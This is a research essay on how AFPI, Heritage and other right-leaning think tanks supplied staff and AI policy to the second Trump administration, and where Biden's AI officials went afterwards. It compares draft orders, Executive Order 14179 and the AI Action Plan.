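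Newt Gingrich, the former House speaker, told Waldman and Bravender that Trump's people thought Heritage's project was mishandled and harmful. He said AFPI understood that its job was to develop policies for Trump, "not to try to sell him on their policies". Gingrich sat on AFPI's board, so he had reason to favour it, but his comparison fits what the two groups did. Heritage published an agenda and hoped the next president would adopt it, while AFPI published less and left Trump more room to call his programme his own.

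Trump's claim of ignorance was not very convincing even then, because several of the authors had held senior posts in his administration. Vought told two visitors that summer that Trump had "blessed" his organisation and was "very supportive of what we do", as DeSmog's *Russell Vought* recounts. The visitors were a journalist and an actor with a hidden camera, posing as relatives of a rich investor. This gave Vought a reason to exaggerate, but Trump's later choices suggest that Vought was mostly telling the truth.

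Within three weeks of winning, Trump picked Vought to run the budget office again. Stephen Miller and Tom Homan, whom Fortune also linked to Project 2025, got senior White House jobs on domestic policy and border enforcement. Heritage had lost its place in the transition and Dans had lost his job because of the scandal, but Trump still appointed people linked to the project whom he already knew and trusted.

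It may have hurt contributors without such ties. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism found 17 contributors to the policy book in the new administration. Hundreds of people had worked on it, but nobody has counted how many of them wanted a government job or how many the transition team turned away. Writing for Project 2025 therefore did not disqualify a candidate, but without those counts we can't tell whether it made an appointment less likely.

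### Who entered government

AFPI did best at the top. Trump chose its people to lead five of the 15 executive departments:

- Brooke Rollins at Agriculture
- Linda McMahon at Education
- Pam Bondi at Justice
- Doug Collins at Veterans Affairs
- Scott Turner at Housing and Urban Development

Trump also picked Lee Zeldin for the Environmental Protection Agency, John Ratcliffe for the CIA, and Kevin Hassett, who had chaired AFPI's academic advisers, for the National Economic Council.

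Counts of how many others followed them vary by source. The shares below assume 4,000 appointed posts, but Brookings put the number higher, so the true shares are slightly lower.

| Who counted | Whom they counted | Number | Share of 4,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Project Against Hate and Extremism | People from AFPI | 27 | 0.7% |
| Global Project Against Hate and Extremism | Contributors to the Project 2025 book | 17 | 0.4% |
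| Global Project Against Hate and Extremism | People from Heritage | 8 | 0.2% |
| AFPI, May 2025 | AFPI alumni | 73 | 1.8% |
| AFPI, April 2026 | AFPI alumni | More than 96 | 2.4% |

The figure of 73 comes from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) itself, and the news site RealClearPolitics reported it on 19 May 2025. AFPI's written statement that day covers only policies and gives no headcount. AFPI published the later figure under its own name, in *AFPI Marks Fifth Anniversary, Highlighting a Year of Action and Results* (Sindelar, 2026). There, interim president Greg Sindelar put the number of alumni who had entered the executive branch at more than 96, with six in the Cabinet, but did not list them. A page on AFPI's website names ten former leaders.

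The critics' count is lower mainly because they searched only for senior leaders, directors and trustees, which they acknowledge probably produced an undercount. For example, the 27 people they name don't include Kash Patel, Trump's choice to run the FBI, who had belonged to AFPI's American Security Team, according to ABC News. AFPI counted alumni of any rank and had an obvious interest in a high total. The critics also wanted AFPI to look influential, though for the opposite reason.

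Adding the critics' figures together would count some people twice. Ratcliffe belonged to AFPI and contributed to the Project 2025 book, and Sherk had worked at both Heritage and AFPI. Scott Glabe, whom Trump put on his Intelligence Advisory Board, had been at AFPI and Vought's Center for Renewing America, for which the critics gave no total.

A past job at a think tank may also have had little to do with an appointment. The White House (2025) announced in January that Kaelan Dorr would return as deputy communications director. Dorr had been AFPI's vice president for communications, but had since worked for MAGA Inc., a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). AFPI can fairly call Dorr an alumnus, but the campaign work more likely explains the appointment.

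Appointees' backgrounds are clearer at the budget office, because in February the White House (2025) published biographies of 11 senior appointees there. Seven of the biographies mention service in the first Trump administration. Only one, Daniel Kowalski's, mentions a post at the Center for Renewing America, although the center's founder ran the budget office. Katharine Sullivan's biography omits her earlier work at AFPI. Most of the others had come from companies, trade associations, advocacy groups or Congress. One had been at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

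Having worked for Trump before seems to have been a more common qualification than a think tank post, though eleven people are too few to represent the whole administration. Brookings researchers found that Trump's team valued loyalty most when choosing staff, and former colleagues could vouch for a candidate's loyalty wherever the candidate had spent the Biden years.

AFPI's 73 alumni filled less than 2 per cent of the appointed posts, a small share for an organisation that people in Washington called a White House in waiting. But AFPI alone claimed almost half as many people in four months as Reagan took from three think tanks in eight years. AFPI people also ran a third of the departments, and a secretary can bring in others. By the critics' count, McMahon was one of six from AFPI in senior posts at Education, and Rollins was one of four at Agriculture. None of the 27 went to the Commerce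 Department, which oversees chip exports and AI testing.

### Planning for 2029 while in power

Heritage kept most of its staff when Trump returned, but over one weekend in December 2025, more than a dozen people left for Advancing American Freedom, a rival group that former vice president Mike Pence had founded. They included everyone on Heritage's legal, economic and data teams, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heritage Foundation Suffers Defections as MAGA Tensions Grow* (2025). They left because of a long argument over the direction in which Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, was taking it. Heritage still had many donors and close ties to Congress, but other conservative think tanks saw a chance to gain influence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative think tanks jostle for influence months after Heritage Foundation exodus*.

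In the spring of 2026, Roberts was already thinking about the end of Trump's term. He told Zerofsky (2026), in *What the Crackup of the Heritage Foundation Says About the Post-Trump Right*, that nobody could institutionalise the instincts of a populist like Trump. A think tank that offered to develop whatever Trump wanted will therefore need another guide if it wants to outlast him.

Smith (2026) reports in *How a MAGA youth movement is training '10,000 Stephen Millers'* that American Moment, a group for younger conservatives, was placing its people in the administration in 2026 and planning for the long term. Many of its recruits will still be early in their careers when Trump leaves office, so a later Republican president could appoint them to more senior jobs.

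AFPI lost its president, its board chair and several senior staff to the administration (Bravender, *Trump-aligned think tank announces new roster for 2nd term*, 2025), and replaced them within two months of the inauguration. Sindelar came from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, which Rollins had also once led, to become interim president. According to the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Expands Leadership Team to Further Advance the America First Movement* (2025), Erika Donalds took over the education centre that Turner had chaired, and Robert Wilkie, a former secretary of veterans affairs, became co-chair of the security centre, a title Keith Kellogg had held before Trump made him an envoy.

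Several of AFPI's new leaders had served in Trump's first Cabinet but did not rejoin the government in 2025. David Bernhardt, a former interior secretary, and Chad Wolf, a former acting secretary of homeland security, became executive vice presidents. AFPI could fill its vacancies quickly because the new administration had hired only some of AFPI's senior people.

Sindelar told Axios that AFPI was thinking "100 years down the road" and wanted to become a permanent institution. The Axios article *America First Policy Institute's "100-year plan" for Trumpism* described AFPI's plans to support the White House from outside and train future officials, with plans extending beyond the end of Trump's term on 20 January 2029. Wolf said AFPI was providing outside support for a movement that was now in government.

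AFPI has stayed close to the Trump administration. In September 2025 the Education Department put it in charge of a coalition of more than 40 groups preparing civics programmes for the country's 250th anniversary, and McMahon signed an ethics waiver so that she could take part despite having worked at AFPI. In January 2026 AFPI bought an office building in Washington for $20 million. By April it had more than 250 team members and chapters in ten states, making it larger than when Trump was out of office. If Republicans lose the presidency in 2028, their officials will be able to move to an organisation that already has staff, money and a building.

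## How much AI expertise did those Republican-aligned groups hold?

The Republican-aligned groups held very little AI expertise before 2025. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) had no AI team, and the Heritage Foundation's technology staff worked mostly on social media, online speech and China. Both groups wanted less regulation, a position they could apply to AI as easily as to energy or banking, but neither was known for work on testing dangerous models or protecting models from theft. When Trump returned to office, he gave the most senior AI jobs to people who had spent the Biden years at technology companies and investment firms. The adviser who did most of the drafting came from a libertarian research centre outside the three groups.

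### The draft order of July 2024

The best evidence that people around Trump were preparing AI policy during the campaign is a draft executive order that leaked in the week of the Republican convention. Its main proposals, according to the Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024), were a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure AI systems against foreign adversaries, and an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations".

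For AI risk, the industry-led agencies were the most important part of the draft. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used emergency powers to make developers of the most powerful new models report their safety tests to the government. The draft would have given industry the lead in judging its own models. Developers know their models better than any official does, which is a reason to give them that role, but they also lose money when a bad test result delays a release. The newspaper didn't report how the new agencies would have handled that conflict.

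The Post named no author. One anonymous source said that AFPI employees had been involved. AFPI's spokeswoman, Hilton Beckham, replied that the document did not represent the organisation's "official position" and was one of thousands of policy ideas AFPI received every month. She didn't deny in her reply that AFPI employees had worked on the draft. The Trump campaign sent the newspaper a link to an old statement that only Trump and his authorised staff could announce policy. AFPI staff probably contributed, but the claim rests on one anonymous source and nothing shows how much they wrote. AFPI was drafting dozens of orders that summer and kept the details private, so its public figures don't settle the matter either.

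The Post also reported that Heritage was drafting AI policies as part of Project 2025, including measures to encourage American research and limit China's access to the technology.

More military spending on AI would probably have helped companies that already worked for the Pentagon, and the Post named Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI. Michael Kratsios, who later became Trump's science adviser, was a managing director at Scale at the time. There is no public evidence that he contributed to the draft.

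### How much of the draft became policy

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back, in a long order that cancelled many of Biden's actions, according to the legal database CounselStack. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is less than two pages long. Trump ordered his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI dominance. He gave the budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos on the government's own use of AI, and gave three advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

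The plan came out on 23 July 2025. It has 28 pages and contains more than 90 federal actions, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The table compares it with the two earlier documents. The Post described only parts of the draft, so the draft may have included proposals marked "not reported".

| Subject | Draft order, July 2024 | Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
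|---|---|---|---|
| Military technology | "Manhattan Projects" | Nothing specific | AI training, a virtual proving ground, and priority access to computing power in a national emergency |
| Testing models | Industry-led agencies | Nothing specific | A government office, CAISI, leads and works with developers |
| Security against foreign adversaries | Industry-led agencies | Nothing specific | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies work with developers |
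| Regulation | Immediate review of "burdensome" rules | Review of actions taken under Biden's order | Review of rules at all agencies, with limits on some funding for states that regulate AI heavily |
| Political bias in AI | Not reported | AI should be free from "ideological bias" | Government buys only from developers whose models it considers objective |
| Chip export controls | Not reported | Nothing specific | Location checks on advanced chips and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines |
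| Biological weapons | Not reported | Nothing specific | Federally funded laboratories must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers |

The regulatory review remained, and by July it covered far more than Biden's order. The plan has no "Manhattan Projects", at least under that name, and its measures for the Defense Department are more ordinary. Trump revived the Manhattan Project comparison in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI for scientific research.

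The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) also dropped the industry-led agencies proposed in its allies' draft. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the testing of advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with the companies that build them. So for the work that matters most for severe risk, the Trump administration kept an office it had inherited from Biden's.

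Even the part that survived is weak evidence of AFPI's influence, since almost any Republican administration would have reviewed Biden's AI rules. The party had already promised in its 2024 platform to repeal his order and support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Executive Order 14179 includes "human flourishing" among the aims of American policy and opposes "engineered social agendas" in AI. Its wording and substance are closer to the platform than to anything the Post reported from the draft.

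The 180-day deadline also suggests that Trump's team had no finished plan for AI. Heritage had a written plan for Ronald Reagan when he won in 1980, but in January 2025 Trump's advisers still had to work out an AI policy. They began by asking the public for ideas and received more than 10,000 comments. A new administration has good reason to seek fresh advice in a field that changes as fast as AI, but groups that had spent years preparing for office would ideally have supplied at least a detailed first draft.

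The plan's writers could also draw on 89 AI recommendations published in December 2024 by a bipartisan House task force, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu. According to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026), many of these match the plan, including those on access to computing power, AI education and better evaluation of models. The committee's Republican majority had reason to present the plan as mainstream, but the overlap shows how hard it is to trace an idea to any one group.

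### The plan's treatment of severe risk

Some of the plan's contributors, whoever they were, understood severe AI risk. In the plan, the White House warned that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Because American models were the most advanced, they would probably show those dangers first, and the government could test them to learn what foreign adversaries would later be able to do. The White House also told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, prepare for AI failures in critical services, and set security standards that would help data centres withstand attacks by foreign states.

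A separate part dealt with research into how models work. Engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes it risky to use in a weapon or an intelligence system. According to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, the planned response included a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and "hackathons" in which outside experts would try to break AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI, which studies how law can reduce risks from advanced AI, welcomed this research and the plans for better testing. It had wanted stronger policies on AI risk for some time, so its approval counts for more than industry praise would.

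Other parts of the plan reflected politics more than expertise. The White House wanted NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that the guide doesn't specifically mention misinformation.

### AI in Project 2025's book

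Heritage's policy book for Project 2025, *Mandate for Leadership*, contains little about AI. Most of that material concerns China, according to Muenster's Brookings commentary, *Project 2025* (2024). The book's contributors wanted the government to invest in American AI, protect it from theft, and stop American companies from helping China catch up. They also suggested using AI to detect Medicare fraud, trade abuses and foreign interference on social media. Muenster found nothing on OpenAI or its competitors, or on AI's effects on jobs, privacy and copyright, and judged the book's AI policy "neither clear nor comprehensive".

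Some chapters touched on subjects that matter for AI risk. Dustin Carmack, who wrote the chapter *Intelligence Community*, had been Heritage's research fellow for cybersecurity, intelligence and emerging technologies, according to The Daily Signal's *Next President Must Prioritize Competing With China in Reforming Intel Agencies*. In the chapter, he proposed giving the director of national intelligence clear authority over "emerging but catastrophic threats such as those posed by bioweapons". He also wanted the intelligence agencies to share more with the Commerce Department's export control bureau, which could help the bureau write better controls. Both ideas are sensible, but he presented neither as a response to AI. The book does recommend using AI to sort through intelligence data, as the magazine Futurism noted.

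This is partly because Heritage published the book in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and contributors had written much of it before AI became a major subject in Washington. Heritage's staff had another 18 months before the election to add to it. The Post's report suggests that they tried, but they didn't publish anything like an AI chapter.

Some 2025 accounts of the book make it sound more definite than it is. Harrison Dupré writes in *The Architects of Project 2025 Are Suddenly Very Concerned About AI Safety* that it called for widespread deregulation of the AI industry. Muenster, who gives page references, found too little on AI regulation to support that. Harrison Dupré may have attributed the Trump administration's later policy to the book.

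Kara Frederick, the director of Heritage's technology centre, knew the industry from her work on counterterrorism and intelligence for Facebook. In July 2024 she told a conservative conference that the right needed its own vision for AI, which she summed up as American values, transparency and self-government. According to *Some ‘Affirmative’ Conservative Solutions to Big Tech Dangers* (Pero, 2024), she wanted a digital bill of rights to protect families' freedom to use computers as they saw fit. She also hoped that American models would compete abroad with Chinese ones trained to promote socialist values. The account is probably sympathetic, because it appeared in The Daily Signal, a news site that Heritage had founded and made independent only the month before. It does not mention AI-assisted weapons or systems that escape human control.

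### Other think tanks on the right

Four other organisations on the right had more AI expertise. They were smaller than Heritage or less close to Trump, and a few people did most of their AI work.

Of these groups, the Foundation for American Innovation, which began as a network of conservatives in Silicon Valley, took severe risk most seriously. In a 2023 *Politico* essay, *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, its chief economist, Samuel Hammond, called for the government to bring the leading AI companies together to make highly capable models safe. The 2024 draft order also invoked the Manhattan Project, but for military technology. That year Hammond also defended a temporary rule that would require companies training the largest models to test them and disclose the results, although he opposed most other AI regulation.

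The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, examined severe risk and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In a long 2023 study, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, senior fellow Adam Thierer argued that global controls on AI would be unworkable and that a body strong enough to enforce them would itself be dangerous. He preferred flexible standards that governments and companies could revise as the technology changed.

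The free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University published guides to AI for policymakers and hired Dean Ball as a research fellow in 2024. Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. But in October 2024 he wrote an article for *Time* with Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI because he doubted it would act responsibly. Although they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, they agreed that leading developers should tell the public more about their models' abilities and safety measures, and should protect employees who reported dangers.

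The Abundance Institute, which opened in Utah in 2024, also campaigned against SB 1047. Neil Chilson, who led its AI work, had been chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission. The institute focused more on keeping regulation from slowing AI down than on what the most dangerous models might do.

The American right had some AI risk expertise before 2025. Hammond and Ball worked on it directly, and Thierer knew the arguments well enough to write at length against them. The larger groups that prepared for Trump's return could have hired people like these or commissioned an AI chapter from them. Either would have cost little compared with AFPI's budget.

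### Where Trump's AI officials had worked

The careers of five officials show where the administration found its own specialists.

| Official | AI post in 2025 | Main work while Biden was president |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Managing director at Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models and works for the Pentagon |
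| David Sacks | Special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency | Partner at Craft Ventures, an investment firm, and co-host of the *All-In* podcast |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm |
| Dean Ball | Senior policy adviser at the Office of Science and Technology Policy | Hoover Institution, then the Mercatus Center |
| Lynne Parker | Adviser to Kratsios and executive director of the president's science council | Head of the White House's national AI office until 2022, then the University of Tennessee |

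Three of the five came from companies, one from think tanks, and one from government and a university. None came from AFPI, Heritage or the Center for Renewing America. This fits the critics' finding that no senior AFPI people went to the Commerce Department. Kratsios and Sacks also signed the action plan, with Marco Rubio, the national security adviser and a former senator.

This sample of five prominent people is small and includes nobody from the export control bureau or CAISI. Less senior advisers may have had different backgrounds. Still, Republicans filled the top White House AI jobs mostly with people who had been working at companies.

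Some of these people had learned about AI policy in government before they went to companies. In February 2019 Trump launched the American AI Initiative, which set federal priorities for research and training, according to the Lexington Institute's *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority*. Kratsios, who became the government's chief technology officer that year, and Parker both worked on it. Scale AI then gave Kratsios a salary, a title and a way to stay close to his subject, roughly as the Center for American Progress had done for Democrats during George W. Bush's presidency. He probably learned more at Scale about how companies train models than he would have at a think tank, but the company had no reason to pay him to write a plan for a future administration.

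Sacks and Krishnan had never served in government. They came to it through Trump's alliance with technology investors, which formed quickly in 2024. That June, Trump attended a fundraiser at Sacks's home and appeared on the podcast *All-In*. Its hosts then discussed on air how Trump might fill his cabinet with technical people, and one of them, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, said such people were "coming out of the woodwork". Fortune (2025) reported that Trump's AI agenda had begun to take shape on investors' podcasts. Trump presented the plan at an event hosted by *All-In* and the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together technology executives and members of Congress.

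Many of these investors had moved towards Trump because they disliked Biden's AI policy. Marc Andreessen, whose firm employed Krishnan, has said that Biden's officials wanted to leave AI to two or three companies under close government control. Andreessen had a large financial interest in preventing that. Whether or not he was right about the officials' intentions, the belief helped bring Trump experienced people whom no think tank had recruited.

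Recruits from companies know the technology and the people who build it, but their investments can create conflicts of interest. The White House had to give Sacks ethics waivers to work on AI and cryptocurrency while he held stakes in technology firms. Companies also employ people for their own purposes, so someone else has to do the policy planning.

Ball filled much of that gap. According to Wikipedia, he was the plan's primary staff drafter. He joined the White House in April 2025 and left in August, soon after the plan came out. The think tank that had prepared him was not one of the groups that had organised for Trump's return. Ball had worked publicly on AI policy for little more than a year when the administration hired him. His newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, which he started in early 2024, probably did as much as his fellowship to make him known.

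Carmack, who had written Project 2025's intelligence chapter, became a director of public policy at Meta, according to a personal newsletter by Leonard. He had been one of the few people at Heritage whose job covered emerging technology, but he worked for a company while his party was in power.

### AFPI starts an AI team

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) announced its first dedicated AI team on 15 October 2025, nearly nine months after Trump took office. *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) introduced four leaders. The chair was Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah who soon afterwards helped found Public First, a political group that supports AI safeguards. Yusuf Mahmood became policy director, Shea Throckmorton ran campaigns, and Ball joined as a fellow two months after leaving the White House.

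Stewart said that the team's approach took "inspiration from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan". One of the plan's drafters later brought his knowledge to the think tank. Ideas usually move in the other direction, with think tanks writing plans that they hope an administration will adopt.

Mahmood and his colleague Matthew Burtell had both learned about AI before joining AFPI. Mahmood had been a law clerk for Senator Todd Young and had worked part-time on AI policy at RAND while finishing law school. Burtell, who studied computer science and mathematics at Yale, had worked at CSET and then as an AI fellow for Senator Cynthia Lummis. AFPI could build a team quickly because organisations that serve both parties had already trained people in AI policy, some of them under Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, worked in Biden's White House and became RAND's president in 2022.

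The team's first major publication, the *America First AI Agenda*, appeared in late 2025. Its four principles are American leadership, human dignity, American security, and efficient government. AFPI rejected heavy regulation, which it compared to the rules that held back nuclear power in the 1970s. It also rejected "blind optimism", by which it meant speeding up AI without safeguards. Much of the agenda concerns political bias in models, help for workers, and chatbots that talk to children about sex or suicide.

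Several of the proposals deal with severe risk:

- Congress should authorise and fund CAISI, so that its existence no longer depends on the administration of the day.
- Agencies should screen orders for synthetic DNA and set security rules for machines that can print it.
- The government should start a crash programme to detect and assess AI projects in hostile countries.
- CAISI should publish guidance on preventing the theft of model weights, and agencies should favour suppliers that follow it.
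- The United States should seek a worldwide ban on selling key chipmaking equipment to China.

This is far more specific than anything AFPI or Heritage had published on AI before the election, and much of it overlaps with what Democratic specialists want. It is weaker on requirements for companies. CAISI's security guidance and AFPI's proposed guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would both be voluntary. AFPI treated controlling AI mainly as a problem of reliability. It proposed research to make sure, for example, that a military system follows its commander's intent, but said little about systems that work reliably towards the wrong goal.

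AFPI's sources suggest that its team had read more widely than its conclusions show. To support a claim about bias against conservatives, AFPI cited a study by Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on the values that AI models develop in training. The study's larger concern was how to control those values as models become more capable. AFPI used only the political finding, perhaps because it thought its readers would care more about that.

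### Disagreeing with a friendly administration

The team soon had to decide how far it could disagree with Trump. In December 2025 he was preparing an order against state AI laws, and some of his supporters thought it gave technology companies too much. Axios reported in *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025) that two alternative drafts were circulating in the administration, with input from AI and family groups on the right. One would have made "human flourishing" the main aim of national AI policy and set up a working group of federal and state officials. The White House dismissed talk of executive orders as speculation.

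On 11 December, Trump signed his own version, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It requires the commerce secretary to identify state laws that conflict with American leadership in AI.

AFPI responded within a week with *An America First Federal AI Framework*, in which Mahmood and Burtell (2025) praised the order but argued for using it narrowly. They wanted the government to act only against "the most egregious state excesses", such as a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. They thought the laws in Utah and Arkansas that protect children or make companies disclose more should stay, or that Congress should replace them with a stronger national standard. They also wanted the government to require AI companies to publish serious security incidents and their own tests for abilities that could threaten national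 security. In the earlier agenda, AFPI had said the government could "require or incentivize" such disclosure.

Tevi Troy worried that think tanks close to a president would stop criticising him. Mahmood and Burtell did criticise, but so politely that a hurried reader might take their paper for an endorsement. That may be the most effective way to influence an administration that values loyalty, but it also makes it less clear to Congress and the public that specialists on the president's own side see a problem.

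### Heritage's work in 2025 and 2026

Heritage's interest in AI safety began with concern for children. In May 2025 Wesley Hodges, acting director of its Center for Technology and the Human Person, attacked Meta on a Heritage podcast because its chatbots had held sexual conversations with minors. He said it was ridiculous to rely on such apps without safeguards. As Harrison Dupré noted, Heritage's political arm was then supporting a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate later removed that provision. Heritage could have defended both positions by arguing for a federal child safety law, but the bill didn't include one.

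A year later, Heritage published its broadest statement on the subject, *Technology and the Human Person* (Swanson and Richards, 2026). Bret Swanson, who had become director of the technology centre, wrote it with Jay Richards, Heritage's vice president for social and domestic policy. The paper aimed to describe the policy landscape before anyone recommended laws, and covered jobs, chips, energy, schools, free speech and bioethics as well as safety.

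Swanson and Richards described two camps on AI safety. In their account, effective altruists fear that AI will cause a catastrophe and want governments and international bodies to step in aggressively, while accelerationists think people can manage the dangers and the benefits are too large to delay. Swanson and Richards rejected both positions and recommended "balanced, U.S.-sovereign safeguards". They opposed a pause in AI development because China might get ahead, and warned that conflicting state laws would damage American companies.

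This summary of the debate is partly fair. Swanson and Richards recognised that people in both parties worry about AI safety and that opinions on it don't follow the usual left-right division. But they oversimplified the first camp. Many specialists who worry about catastrophe want national testing rules rather than global government, and Hammond was one of them. Swanson and Richards also listed "sentient killer robots" among that camp's fears, although a system wouldn't need to be sentient to help someone make a pathogen.

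Swanson and Richards did not explain what their balanced safeguards would be. An official at CAISI who read their paper would not learn which models to test, what result should delay a release, or whether a company could refuse. AFPI had answered some of those questions six months earlier. Heritage was just beginning in June 2026, more than three years after its Project 2025 book and nearly a year after the White House's plan. Swanson and Richards might reasonably reply that they deliberately started with the landscape because technology laws written in haste often go wrong.

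Swanson and Richards discuss a recent dispute that shows why a governing party still needs outside experts. The AI company Anthropic had a Pentagon contract that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and when the two sides couldn't agree, it treated the company as a supply chain risk. Soon afterwards, the White House sought to make Anthropic's most advanced model available to all federal agencies. Swanson and Richards observed that few policy experts understood the details during the dispute. A conservative think tank with experienced AI specialists could have explained them to Congress at the time.

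Heritage was also poorly placed to build such a team. It had lost the leaders of its legal, economic and data centres in the departures of December 2025, and Zerofsky described an ideological and generational civil war inside the organisation. AFPI, by contrast, had money, a friendly administration and a former White House drafter to consult, and it produced detailed proposals within weeks of announcing its team. Being close to power can therefore help a think tank learn a new field quickly, if it hires people who already know the subject.

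## Where did the Biden administration's AI officials go after January 2025?

Most of the best-known officials who made AI policy under Joe Biden moved to universities and think tanks. Fewer joined AI companies, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, and a few went into state government or election campaigns. The administration had also hired many AI specialists as career staff, but a large number of them lost their jobs in 2025.

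| Destination | Official | Work under Biden | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser for AI | Assistant professor, Johns Hopkins University |
| | Arati Prabhakar | Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy | Executive fellow, University of California, Berkeley |
| | Asad Ramzanali | Chief of staff in the same office | Director of AI and technology policy, Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator |
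| | Jake Sullivan | National security adviser | Professor, Harvard Kennedy School |
| | Alondra Nelson | Acting director of the science office; left the White House in 2023 | Professor, Institute for Advanced Study |
| | Diane Staheli | White House AI adviser; head of responsible AI at the Pentagon | Senior technical staff, MIT Lincoln Laboratory |
| Think tank or advocacy group | Saif Khan | AI adviser to the commerce secretary | Fellow, Institute for Progress |
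| | Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Adviser to the commerce secretary on AI and chips | Fellow, Carnegie Endowment |
| | Bruce Reed | White House deputy chief of staff | Head of AI, Common Sense Media |
| AI company | Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator, National Security Council | Head of national security policy, Anthropic |
| | Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the AI Safety Institute | Head of beneficial deployments, Anthropic |
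| | Joel Meyer | Senior posts at Homeland Security | Head of federal civilian work, Anthropic |
| State government | Michael Boyce | Head of Homeland Security's AI Corps | Senior AI adviser to Maryland's governor |
| Election campaign | Nik Marda | Policy adviser in the White House's national AI office | Mozilla, then manager of a congressional campaign |

The table can't show what share of Biden's AI staff went where, because it covers fourteen people whose public profiles make them easy to trace. The groups also overlap. Aspen Digital's *Alondra Nelson* profile mentions a fellowship at the Center for American Progress as well as her professorship. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) lists Chhabra's visiting fellowship at the Hoover Institution before his job at Anthropic, so someone who recorded only the first title would count him as a think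 tank scholar.

### Universities

Asad Ramzanali, who worked in the White House science office, now works in Washington for a policy centre at Vanderbilt. Before joining the White House, he worked on corporate strategy at the software company Intuit and spent four years on Capitol Hill, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Asad Ramzanali* page. He testified to a House subcommittee on AI less than five months after Biden left office (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2025). His centre also drew senators from both parties to an event on AI. Vanderbilt Law School quoted the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, who warned that AI companies were laying the groundwork for bailouts, and the Republican Marsha Blackburn, who wanted a single set of federal rules.

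Working at a university lets Asad Ramzanali say what he thinks. In March 2026 he wrote an article about preparing for an AI bubble, listed on TIME's *Asad Ramzanali* page. That August he argued in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026) that the government should ban business models built on surveillance. Saying that in public would be hard for someone with a policy job at Meta or Google. He also admitted that several well-regarded technology bills he had helped write in Congress never became law.

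Ben Buchanan coordinated the Biden administration's work on AI and now teaches at Johns Hopkins, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan* profile. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he discussed the small White House team that pushed early for chip export controls. In May 2026 he published a *New York Times* article with Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan. They called for tighter chip controls and mandatory safety audits of frontier models (the most capable models at any given time), according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Ball-Buchanan-Bipartisan-AI-Security-May-2026* (2026). A professor can write with someone from the other party without checking whether the article suits a company's interests.

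Prabhakar, who ran the science office, took a technology policy fellowship at Berkeley, according to Tech Policy Press' *Arati Prabhakar* page. Sullivan went to Harvard, where he has criticised Trump's decision to relax chip controls. While in office, he had overseen a classified simulation of an AI arms race with China. In an interview published by techyes, he admitted that his team never considered that "we would actually be rolling back our export controls". He still couldn't describe the simulation's results, because former officials must protect classified information wherever they work.

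Some academics kept their academic jobs while in government. The political theorist Rob Reich took public service leave from Stanford to become senior adviser to the AI Safety Institute, according to Axios (2024). Alondra Nelson has been on the faculty of the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, since 2019, according to its *Alondra Nelson* page. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Alondra Nelson* profile dates her White House service to 2021 to 2023, so she left well before the election. Such leave costs a party nothing and removes most of the risk of a short spell in government, but it only helps people who already have secure academic posts.

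### Think tanks and advocacy groups

Saif Khan, who has degrees in physics and law, is now a fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that studies innovation policy. According to IFP's *Saif Khan* page, he has worked on semiconductors or AI at Georgetown University's CSET, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department, and has advised the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

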